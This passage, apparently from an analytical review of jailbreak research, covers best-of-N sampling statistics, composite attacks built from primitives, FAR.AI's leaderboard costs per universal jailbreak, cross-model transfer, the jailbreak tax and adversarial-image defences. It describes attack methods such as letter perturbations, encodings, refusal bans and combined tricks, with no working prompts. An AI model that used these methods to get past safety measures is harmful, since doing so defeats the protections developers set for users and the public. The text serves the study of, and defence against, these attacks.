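$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR@}N) \sim C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b}$$

which is the formula that Hughes and colleagues had found by fitting curves. The second theorem is the converse. If the average follows a power law with exponent $b$, then under mild conditions the density near zero *must* be proportional to $p^{b-1}$. The slope of the curve therefore depends entirely on the most resistant requests.

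This explains why one model in the original experiments, Llama 3 8B, broke faster than any power law. Every request to it got through within the 10,000 tries, so no group of extremely resistant requests slowed the average down.

It also means that the exponent partly depends on which test requests were chosen. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws may appear because benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulties, and because researchers are more likely to take an interest in a neat pattern. Some requests do seem harder to jailbreak across models. When Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of tries needed, the rankings for different models usually correlated at 0.6 to 0.8.

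### A worked example

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of $p$ with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and a small $\alpha$ means that many requests have a $p$ close to zero. The average failure rate then has an exact formula and a simple approximation for large $N$:

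$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Feng and colleagues used $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=4$ in a simulation. With these values, the average $p$ is $0.4/4.4$, or about 9%, and the failure rate for large $N$ is about $1.69\,N^{-0.4}$. The table compares this case with a model on which $p$ is 9% for every request, and with one whose developer has divided every $p$ by ten.

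| Tries per request | Same $p$ for every request | $p$ varies (Beta) | $p$ varies, every $p$ divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% | 8% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 74% | 40% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 89% | 74% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 96% | 89% |

The first two models look identical when each request is tried only once, but after 100 tries the second still refuses a quarter of the requests, while the first refuses almost none.

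Dividing every $p$ by ten moves the results down by about one row, so the attacker needs ten times as many tries for the same success rate. If the price per try stayed the same, the $9 attack on GPT-4o would cost about $90. This is a real improvement, but it only lowers the success rate of an attacker who can afford 10,000 tries from 96% to 89%. To lower that rate to 9%, the developer would have to divide every $p$ by almost 9,000.

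Dividing every $p$ by the same number changes $a$ in the power law but not $b$. Hughes and colleagues found that $b$ was similar for many models while $a$ varied a lot. We would expect this if better defences mostly make every request harder by a similar factor, without making some requests immune. But they tested all the models on the same requests, which could also have made $b$ similar.

### Predicting many tries from a few

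Developers want to know the success rate at 1,000 tries without running 1,000 tries on every request. Estimating each request's $p$ from its share of successes in 100 tries makes the predicted rate too low. The error comes from the requests that matter most, those that never got through in 100 tries, because their estimated $p$ is zero and they are predicted never to succeed. In the worked example, this method would predict a success rate of 74% at 1,000 tries, the same as at 100, when the true figure is 89%.

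Feng and colleagues instead fit the Beta distribution to the number of successes on each request. They then scale up from the measured success rate at $n$ tries:

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

In the worked example, 26.4% of requests still fail after 100 tries. Multiplying this by $(1/10)^{0.4}$, or 0.398, gives 10.5%, so the predicted success rate at 1,000 tries is 89.5%.

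They tested the method with three attacks, two models and two automatic judges. When they predicted ASR@1000 from 100 tries, the average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. These are some of the results for GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with one of the judges:

| Attack | Measured ASR@1000 | Obvious method | Beta method |
|---|---|---|---|
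| Random changes to letters | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| A model trained to write adversarial endings | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| A model trained to rewrite requests | 99.97% | 97.5% | 99.7% |

The trained adversarial endings worked better than random letter changes when each attack got one try, but the random changes had overtaken them by 15 tries. A one-try test can therefore misrank attacks for an attacker who has more tries, and it could misrank models or defences in the same way.

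An automatic judge's errors also accumulate with repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, then 1,000 failed tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. Hughes and colleagues reduced this problem by checking flagged replies by hand. Feng and colleagues predict the success rate measured by automatic judges, which may be higher than the true rate.

It also makes sense to measure the hardest requests more carefully, because they determine the success rate at large $N$. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for one common estimator, it is best to give more tries to items with a low $p$. In simulations, this helped greatly when there were many easy items and a few very hard ones. On real data, its benefit was hard to separate from that of the rest of the method.

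A developer may test hundreds or thousands of prompts before release, but users will send vastly more, and the worst of those may be much more effective than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each test prompt's chance of producing a harmful output, even when that chance was far too small to show up in one try. They then extrapolated from the ten most effective prompts to larger sets. When they used 900 prompts to predict how effective the worst of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of their tests on dangerous chemicals and biological agents.

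An error of a factor of ten is large, but the forecast is still useful for telling whether a failure is likely to appear once in a thousand tries or once in a million. Its main limitation is that it holds only if the prompts after release come from the same source as the test prompts. An attacker who invents a new kind of prompt can succeed much more often than forecast.

### Is it really a power law?

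The latest work casts doubt on the power law. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) attacked five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 400 harmful requests. If the power law is right, the exponent should settle at a constant value, but it kept growing, from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries.

Some initial growth in the exponent is normal, because the power law applies only at large $N$. In the worked example, the exponent is only 0.14 at two tries, then rises to 0.4 and stays there. Biroli saw no sign of the exponent levelling off, and argues that the distribution of $p$ is closer to log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of $p$ follows a bell curve. A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely resistant requests than a Beta distribution, so an attacker with a very large number of tries does better than the power law predicts.

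To test this, Biroli fitted both distributions to results from up to 100 variations per request, then predicted the share of requests that would still not have succeeded after up to 10,000. On two Qwen models, the log-normal predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta predictions were off by 1.7 on one model and almost 2 on the other.

When people reviewed a sample of the main judge's decisions in these experiments, they judged only 14% of the flagged replies to be harmful. A stricter judge was right 79% of the time, and the log-normal predictions were still better with that judge. Most of the experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which an ordinary user can't do, but a smaller test that changed letters instead gave similar results.

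I would not assume that the same holds for much larger models — 

though the original experiments contain a hint that it might. Hughes and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o's failures fell slightly faster than a power law, and their forecasts were too low for the most vulnerable models. If the exponent does keep growing, forecasts based on a power law make models look safer than they are.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report a different departure. When they sampled replies to plain harmful requests, the failure rate fell as a power law. When they added adversarial text, such as the strings that GCG finds, it fell much faster on some models, and they describe it with an extra exponential factor:

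$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N \sim C\,N^{-\nu}\,e^{-\mu N}$$

In their theory, $\mu$ is zero if some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe. If $\mu$ is above zero, an attack on even the most resistant request has a chance of about $\mu$ of succeeding per try (when $\mu$ is small), and the attack's failure rate starts to fall exponentially after roughly $1/\mu$ tries. They saw this exponential decline clearly on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, but a stronger OpenAI model still followed something close to a power law under attack.

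Biroli thinks the exponential part of the curve may come from having too few test requests. Once every request but the hardest has succeeded, the curve describes that request alone, and the chance that a single request is still failing always falls exponentially with the number of attempts. In Biroli's data, the curve became exponential earlier for small random subsets of the requests than for larger ones, as this explanation predicts.

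This is a good reason not to treat an exponential ending as proof that every request has a minimum chance of success. But Biroli tested this on different attacks, so the results with adversarial strings could still have another cause. Repeating the adversarial-string experiments with many more requests would help show which explanation is right. If the switch to an exponential happens after more tries as the set of requests grows, the set's size causes it, but if the switch doesn't move, there probably is a minimum.

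### When another try is not a new attempt

All these formulas assume that the tries are independent. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that some of their own tries in *Depth, Not Breadth* were not. They had sent a model 100 copies of the same encoded request at temperature zero, so in effect they made one attempt and counted it 100 times. They couldn't see the mistake by reading the replies, since every reply was genuine. After finding it, they raised the temperature and reran all the experiments.

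They recommend a simple check: counting how many of the replies to each request are different. In their corrected experiments, typically 97% to 100% of the replies were different. A low percentage doesn't always mean something is wrong, because a filter may return the same standard refusal every time it blocks a message.

The number of tries against a filter can also be misleading, because repeating the same message may add little. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a Meta filter that reads a message before the model does, on 100 harmful requests. When they sent the same encoded version of a request 100 times, the filter passed every copy for 10 of the requests and no copies for 86. When they changed letters at random instead, so that each message was different, only 2.6% of the messages passed, compared with 13.2% of the encoded ones. But at least one version passed for 53 requests,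 compared with 14 for the encoded messages.

After getting past the filter, a request still had to get a harmful answer from the model behind it, Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave harmful answers to 16 of the requests with changed letters and 13 of the encoded ones, a difference too small to mean much.

Varying a request gives the attacker a new chance only if it changes something that the particular filter responds to. Paraphrasing got at least one version of 86 requests past Llama Guard, while changing letters did so for 53. Against another filter, WildGuard, paraphrasing worked for 67 requests and changing letters for 93.

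A defence can also give the attacker extra chances through randomness. SAGE, for example, has the model assess whether a request is harmful as part of answering it, so every retry produces a fresh assessment. With normal sampling, an attack on Llama-3.1-8B with SAGE succeeded on 59 of 100 requests within 100 tries, compared with 16 at temperature zero. Without a defence, setting the temperature to zero only reduced the number from 96 to 83. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend making the safety decision in a separate step that gives the same answer every time.

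The Beta model also fitted some of their results poorly. Many requests never got through in 100 tries, so they added a group with $p$ exactly zero and fitted a Beta distribution to the rest. For Llama-3.1-8B with SAGE, this fit gave a success rate of 55.3% at 100 tries, but they had measured 67.0%. Some requests got through on nearly every try and many others very rarely, which one Beta curve can't describe. Because the fit was wrong even for the data it came from, they drew no conclusions about larger numbers of tries.

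### Does the chance per try have a floor?

If each try independently succeeds with probability $p$ above zero, an attacker with unlimited tries will eventually succeed. This is true however small $p$ is, so we can infer little from it about practical security.

The debate about basic limits depends on whether developers can keep lowering $p$, and we can't learn that from one model's curve. We also can't tell whether $p$ is zero for some requests, because if a request fails 10,000 times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that $p$ is below about 0.03%.

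Imagine two models that differ only on the most resistant 5% of requests. These requests never get through on the first model, but each try has a one-in-a-million chance on the second. After 10,000 tries per request, the models' overall success rates differ by about 0.05 percentage points, which is too little to measure with a few hundred requests. After a million tries, 63% of the resistant requests have got through on the second model and none on the first.

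A model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every possible reply some probability, so $p$ is never exactly zero unless something else blocks the reply, though a probability of $10^{-50}$ is zero in practice.

Halder and colleagues describe a minimum across requests for one model under one kind of attack, and another model might have a lower one. To find evidence of a basic limit, researchers would have to measure $p$ under a series of better training methods and see whether it stops falling. The deeper training that Qi and colleagues tried made repeated sampling much less effective against Llama-2-7B, so the original model was far from any such limit.

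### When tries are not free

Feng and colleagues assume an attacker who can automate thousands of tries. This is realistic when the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer. A company that hosts the model can limit how many requests each user sends and close accounts that look suspicious.

Better training helps much more when tries are limited. In the worked example, dividing every $p$ by ten reduced the success rate at 10,000 tries from 96% to only 89%. If the company limits the attacker to 20 tries per request, the same improvement reduces the rate from 52% to about 15%.

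Account bans add a cost to every failure. Suppose that each failed try has a chance $d$ of getting the account closed. The attacker's chance of succeeding before that happens is

$$\frac{p}{p+d(1-p)}$$

With $p$ at 0.1% and $d$ at 5%, this is about 2%, so the attacker goes through about 50 accounts for each success. If the developer divides $p$ by ten, the attacker needs about 500. Doubling $d$ roughly doubles the number of accounts. Best-of-N attacks should be fairly easy to detect, since they produce long runs of nearly identical harmful requests, most of which fail.

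Attackers can respond to a limit on tries by opening many accounts, spreading their tries over time, or combining best-of-N with another attack that raises $p$. They can also practise first on an open-weight model, where no one counts their tries. How much a limit helps therefore depends on how hard it is to get new accounts and how well the company can link accounts belonging to the same person.

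Limits on each user also don't prevent failures spread across many users. Jones and colleagues point out that deployed models answer billions of queries a day. If a million people each send one harmful request with a $p$ of one in 100,000, about ten will get an answer on their first try.

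## Why do tricks combine, and are new tricks new?

An attacker with a limited number of tries needs each one to be more likely to work, and combining tricks is one way to achieve that. A simple trick that can be combined with others is called a primitive, and an attack built from two or more primitives is a composite attack. A few dozen primitives can make hundreds of millions of composites, so a jailbreak that looks new may only be a new combination of existing primitives.

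### When a combination beats its parts

A harmful request has to get through several stages before it does the attacker any good. The filters must let it pass, the model must agree to answer, and the model must still understand what the attacker wants. The chance of success is a product:

$$P = P(\text{passes filters}) \times P(\text{model complies}) \times P(\text{model understands})$$

Each factor here is the chance of getting through that stage after getting through the earlier ones.

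Suppose 5% of plain harmful requests pass the filters, and the model complies with 5% of those. One trick raises the share that passes the filters to 60%, and another raises the compliance rate to 60%. Either trick alone succeeds 3% of the time, but the two together succeed 36% of the time. Combining two tricks that help at the same stage adds much less. Tricks can also interfere with each other. If the combination is so convoluted that the model can parse only half of the requests, the success rate falls from 36% to 18%.

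Wei and colleagues tested combinations in 2023, on the same 32 requests they used for single tricks:

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Ban on refusal language | 25% | 16% |
| Encoding | 34% | 38% |
| All three | 56% | 66% |
| All three, plus a restriction on style | 69% | 84% |
| The same, plus demands about content and format | 94% | 81% |

The first two tricks exploit competing objectives and the encoding trick exploits mismatched generalisation, so we would expect their effects to add up. If the three tricks had been tried separately and had failed independently, at least one would have worked on about 61% of requests to GPT-4 and 48% to Claude v1.3. A single request combining all three did about as well on GPT-4 and clearly better on Claude.

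The last additions helped on GPT-4 but not on Claude, where the final two rows differ by one request. The more complex combinations failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, apparently because the model couldn't follow them. It also couldn't answer a harmless question in the same form.

Combining a trick with repeated sampling can greatly reduce the number of tries an attack needs. When Hughes and colleagues added many-shot jailbreaking to their best-of-N attack, that number fell from about 6,000 to 274.

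Sometimes combining tricks helps only because it gives an attacker more distinct attacks to try, each no stronger than the tricks it combines. In *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, Huang (2024) built random chains from 20 ways of disguising text, which made thousands of different attacks possible. Each chain had a modest chance of working, roughly the same as a single disguise. But with 25 different chains per request, at least one worked on 84% to 91% of requests to five models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

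In *h4rm3l*, Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024) automated the search for good combinations. They had a language model write composites, tested each one on five harmful requests, and fed the more successful ones back as examples for the next round. Across 10,460 composites, success generally rose with the number of primitives. The search method may explain part of this trend. It kept building on whatever had worked, so the longest composites may also have been the most refined. The scores were also rough, because the automatic judge was right only 78% of the time.

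Adding another trick doesn't always raise the success rate. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, combined up to three tricks against gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The only trick they report by itself had a success rate of 14.3%, the best pair 71.4%, and all three together also 71.4%. Without results for the other two tricks alone, we can't tell whether the best pair beat the stronger of its two tricks. They suggest that combinations overload the model's reasoning about safety, but they didn't test this directly.

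### 1,500 composites against four leading models

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, prepared in July 2026, tested composites on a much larger scale. The researchers collected 67 primitives, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted most of these because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of well-known attacks.

The collection has 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request, and 21 optional additions, such as an appeal to a false authority. There are also 17 transforms, which change the form of the text, and 6 follow-up messages. A composite uses one core strategy, any selection of the additions and at most one transform. Each addition is either in or out, which gives $2^{21}$ selections, and there are 18 choices of transform if we count "none":

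$$23 \times 2^{21} \times 18 \approx 868 \text{ million}$$

Choosing one follow-up or none multiplies this by seven, to about 6 billion. Some pieces don't fit together, so FAR.AI puts the number of valid composites in the hundreds of millions. It allowed only one transform because models tend not to understand text that has gone through several.

The researchers drew 1,000 composites at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies about evenly. The researchers ran all 1,500 against the flagship models of four companies, in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they tested in three rounds. In each domain, a composite had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests, then half of 24 others, and finally 75% of the full set of 72. FAR.AI counted a composite as a universal jailbreak if it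 passed the last round in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random composites | Among 500 expert composites | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

These counts are probably too low. When people checked a sample of 600 replies, they found that the automatic judges had missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the other replies.

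The expert's composites were 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal on Grok 4.5, and 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert mostly used a small set of primitives that raise the success rate, while the random composites also included some that do nothing or lower it.

The expert and random composites tended to succeed on the same combinations of model and domain. FAR.AI ranked the ten combinations that involved a vulnerable model by average success rate, once for each set of composites. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean identical rankings. FAR.AI concludes that expertise strengthens attacks on weak points that random search already exposes, but doesn't uncover different kinds of weakness.

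I think this goes a little further than the evidence. The correlation shows that the same domains were weakly defended against both sets, but a new kind of attack might also work best where defences are weakest. The expert also had to choose from the same 67 primitives, and so had little opportunity to find a new kind of weakness.

### How FAR.AI estimates the cost of a jailbreak

The $58 and $278 figures are averages, the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. But an attacker may need only one jailbreak, and some of those found are minor variants of each other. An appendix to the study therefore estimates what a careful attacker would spend to find a first jailbreak.

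This attacker tests each composite on 8 requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. Composites that survive get a full test of 103 requests, enough to be reasonably sure that they reach 75%. The estimated cost is

$$\bar{c} \times \left[8 + \bar{s}\,(103-8)\right] \times \frac{n}{\sum_v w_v} \times r$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average price of one attempt, $\bar{s}$ is the average chance that a composite passes the first test, $n$ is the number of composites, and $w_v$ is the chance that composite $v$ passes both tests. The bracketed term is the average number of attempts per composite. If 5% of composites pass the first test, this average is about 13, compared with 103 for an attacker who gives every composite the full test.

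The last factor, $r$, corrects for redundant candidates. For each pair of composites $u$ and $v$, the researchers calculate an overlap $\rho_{uv}$, the number of primitives the two share divided by the number that appear in either. They leave out primitives that every composite contains. Then

$$r = \frac{\sum_{u,v} w_u w_v \rho_{uv}}{\sum_v w_v^2}$$

For ten equally promising composites that all overlap to the same degree $\rho$, $r$ is $1+9\rho$. If the ten have nothing in common, $r$ is 1 and the estimate doesn't change. If each pair overlaps by half, $r$ is 5.5, and if all ten are the same idea, $r$ is 10.

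| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | none found | none found |

Skipping the first test would raise these estimates to $719–$954 for Grok 4.5 and $1,900–$6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The correction for redundancy is debatable. An attacker who draws composites from this pool at random will find a working one equally fast, on average, whether or not the working ones resemble each other. Redundancy matters more to the developer, who may be able to stop ten near-copies with one repair, and to an attacker with a different pool, which might not contain the idea those copies share. The corrected figure is therefore better as a measure of how exposed a model is than as a forecast of what an attacker will spend.

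Where random search found nothing, FAR.AI gives a lower bound on the cost of about $14,200, which applies only to random search. FAR.AI's public announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the spread between the models as more than a hundredfold. All the cost estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

The test also left out adaptive attacks. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, says that FAR.AI deliberately didn't make the test as hard as possible. Even so, random combinations of mostly public tricks jailbroke two of the four flagship models of July 2026.

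### Is novelty running out?

Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) write in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* that finding a new jailbreak no longer counts as a significant research contribution. Citing 2025 work by Dabas and colleagues, they add that many new jailbreaks turn out to be rediscoveries. This suggests a "dictionary" account of novelty, in which a limited set of old skills is enough to describe most new attacks.

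Two results fit this account. FAR.AI built its collection mostly from mechanisms that were already public, and the collection still broke two flagship models. *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that records which earlier attacks worked and uses those records to choose and adapt the next attack. It succeeded on 90% of requests on average across seven models, compared with 73% for the best existing method. However, all seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and the records seem to come from attacks on those same models. The experiment therefore shows that old tricks can be reused on new requests, but it provides little evidence about new models.

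Shukla and colleagues studied how well an attacker without expertise could choose from a long list of known jailbreaks. They gave 70 of them to a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial and error which option works best. The algorithm learned from attempts on about 9,000 requests and was then tested on 1,239 new requests to 15 open-weight models. When it could try five jailbreaks on each new request, success rates averaged as high as 97%.

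When they then removed the 60 most effective jailbreaks from the list, several of the algorithms still succeeded on about 50% of requests using the remaining ten. Choosing among those ten at random succeeded on about 20%. Plain requests with no jailbreak succeeded about 44% of the time, so the ten weak jailbreaks helped the attacker very little, and choosing among them at random was much worse than just asking. The result is therefore not strong evidence that attackers can make do with weak old tricks.

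Removing the best jailbreaks did so little damage partly because the researchers ranked them by their average over all 15 models, and a jailbreak that is poor on average can be good against one model. On gpt-oss-20b, one of the best jailbreaks overall succeeded on only 6% of requests, while an algorithm choosing from the full list reached 49%. The list also contained many substitutes, and in another test, success hardly depended on whether the algorithm had any of the 16 jailbreaks that worked on at least 60% of requests on average.

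Another problem with the dictionary account is that whether a trick counts as new depends on how broadly an entry is defined. If "changing the form of the request" is one entry, then misspelling, translation and verse are all the same skill, and nothing has been new since 2023. If every encoding is its own entry, new entries appear all the time. A fair test would have to define the entries before anyone sees the attacks they are meant to describe.

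Huang's results support the finer division. On every model tested, the 20 disguises together jailbroke far more requests than any one of them, so different disguises succeed on different requests. In Doumbouya and colleagues' experiments, the choice of entries also mattered to attackers, because automatic recombination depended heavily on ideas that people had already had. With ready-made primitives, the 20 best composites against GPT-4o averaged over 80% success by the tenth round of the search. When the search had only two generic primitives, the average was still below 70% after 80 rounds.

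Old tricks are therefore effective against weakly defended models, but I don't think this shows that attackers are running out of new ones. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's composites. To break them, an attacker needs either much better luck in combining tricks from the collection or a trick that isn't in it.

### Why a jailbreak can work on several models

An attacker can save effort by developing a jailbreak on one model and using it on another. This might work because models trained on much the same text represent requests in similar ways. A trick that suppresses the internal signal for refusal in one model could then do the same in another.

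Shukla and colleagues found that knowledge of which jailbreaks work often carries over from one model to another. When their algorithm learned on the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and then attacked the 27-billion-parameter version, it succeeded on 87% of requests, two percentage points less than when it learned on the larger version itself. Learning on a 4-billion-parameter version still led to success on 82%. After learning on a large Llama model, the algorithm succeeded on between 83% and 91% of requests to Gemma 3 models of four sizes. It did much worse against Grok, a company-hosted system, where it succeeded on 21% of requests after learning on a small Llama model.

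We can't tell from these experiments whether shared representations are the cause, because the researchers didn't compare the models' internal states. The models could also have similar gaps because their developers used similar safety training. Findings on how common transfer is also conflict. Doumbouya and colleagues found that the best composites against one model were rarely as effective against others. Attacks optimised for Llama-3-70B didn't even transfer to Llama-3-8B, but attacks optimised for any of the six models worked well on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5.

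FAR.AI's counts are further evidence of transfer. Of the same 500 expert composites, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since $385+231-500=116$, at least 116 must have been universal on both models, though perhaps in different domains. None of the 500 was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Whatever these two models have in common with Grok and Gemini, their safeguards stopped the attacks from carrying over.

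### Does a jailbroken model answer worse?

Stacking tricks could make a jailbreak less useful to the attacker, because a model that also has to decode text or play a role may give worse answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They couldn't easily check whether instructions for a weapon were correct, so they trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as maths and biology. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. All the jailbreaks they tried got past the refusals on maths, but accuracy fell by up to 92%.

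*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the loss as close to zero for many-shot jailbreaking and above 90% for attacks in which another language model rewrites the request. The loss may be so high for the rewriting attacks because rewriting a question can change what is being asked.

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the measurement on newer and stronger models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and asked harmless multiple-choice questions about biology and other sciences. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of prompting the model to reason and kept the best score, as a determined attacker might. Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could think for as long as possible. Even when jailbroken, it scored higher on all five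 tests than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

Much of the difference came from decoding ability. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 disguised the text with a cipher, and Opus 4.5 could decode some ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Most of the penalty disappears once a model can decode the text. By contrast, GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from complex combinations only because it couldn't understand them.

Longer jailbreaks still reduced accuracy more. The rank correlation between the number of tokens a jailbreak added and the drop in accuracy was 0.69, and it was 0.85 on the test that needed the most reasoning. Averaged over all models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on that test and by 12.0% on one that mostly needed recall.

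These losses matter more if a task has many steps. Suppose a jailbreak lowers the chance of getting each step right by 7.7%, and the attacker needs to get ten steps in a row right. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten right falls by about 55%. With a loss of 33.1% per step, it falls by about 98%. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals carried out a longer task on its own, and a selection of the jailbreaks lowered its performance by 40% on average.

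FAR.AI cites this study as evidence that the tax disappears as models become more capable. That is nearly true of the strongest model when it recalls facts, but the results for reasoning and longer tasks don't support it yet. The results also cover only one company's models and use harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones. Still, the trend weakens any developer's hope that a jailbroken model will be too confused to be dangerous.

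### What a small set of primitives would mean for defenders

If most attacks come from a small set of primitives, developers don't have to train against hundreds of millions of composites. Every composite in FAR.AI's collection contains one of 23 core strategies, so a model that fully resisted those 23 in any form would resist every composite. Training a model to resist one of the optional additions does much less, because about half of the composites don't use it.

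Repairs are rarely that complete. A model may recognise a core strategy in plain text but miss it when a transform disguises it. Shida and colleagues argue that models learn to handle tricks one at a time and not in combination, and that developers can't cover every combination in training. FAR.AI therefore recommends testing combinations as well as single tricks, and using several layers of safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. A second layer adds little if the same disguise gets past both the filter and the model, so extra layers help most when they have different weaknesses.

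Long combinations also give defenders something to look for. Shida and colleagues suggest running extra checks on unusually complex inputs. An attacker would then have to choose between a simple attack that the model may already resist and a complicated one that triggers these checks and may make the model's answer worse.

New primitives would still favour the attacker. By the count above, one new core strategy adds about 38 million composites, not counting follow-ups, and one new optional addition doubles the total. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills* models the contest as a game in which the attacker combines skills to hide harmful intent, and finds that the attacker has inherent advantages.

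The size of those advantages in practice depends on whether a model trained to resist single tricks also resists combinations of them. Developers could test this by training one copy of a model on single primitives and another on combinations, then attacking both with new combinations. If the first copy did as well as the second, training on 67 primitives would cover hundreds of millions of attacks. If it did much worse, developers would have to train on combinations too, and test each new primitive together with all the old ones.

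## What did ten years of adversarial images teach about defences?

Image-recognition researchers have faced a narrower version of this problem since 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network mislabel it. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly on purpose to make a model get it wrong. Unlike jailbreaks, adversarial images have an exact definition of success and a public leaderboard, so we can check how well defences have held up.

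### A problem with clear rules

Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each pixel has three brightness values between 0 and 255, and the attacker may change each by at most 8. Researchers write this limit as 8/255 because they rescale brightness to between 0 and 1. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under attack. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, an ordinary network labels 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, but its robust accuracy is 0.0%.

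In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that adversarial images work because neural networks behave too much like linear functions, so many tiny changes add up. Suppose a network's score for "cat" is a weighted sum of an image's 3,072 brightness values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and every weight has the same size $w$. If an attacker moves each value by 8/255 in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by about $96w$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only $1.7w$.

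To find the right directions, the attacker uses the gradient, which shows how the network's error would change if each brightness value changed slightly:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the network's weights, $L$ the loss (a measure of error) and $\varepsilon$ the budget. The attack takes a single step, yet one network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* reproduces the best-known example, in which an unnoticeable change makes a network label a panda as a gibbon.

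### Training against the worst case

The natural defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked images with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a contest between an attacker and a defender:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

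The attacker picks the change $\delta$ that causes the largest loss, from the set $S$ of all changes within the budget. The defender picks the weights that minimise this worst-case loss, averaged over all images. If the loss stays small enough for *every* allowed change, no attack within the budget can succeed.

Nobody can find the worst change exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. This attack takes many small steps along the gradient and, after each one, pulls the image back within the allowed distance from the original. For several images, they started the attack from 100,000 random points and ended at a similar loss nearly every time. They concluded that much worse changes, if any existed, would be hard to find with gradients.

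"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reported a CIFAR-10 network that kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attack tried on it. The network had to be much larger than one that only labels unaltered images. The paper presented these results as a sign that secure networks were within reach.

### Defences that failed under better attacks

Most other defences from those years did much worse against attacks designed for them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that in 2017 Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted.

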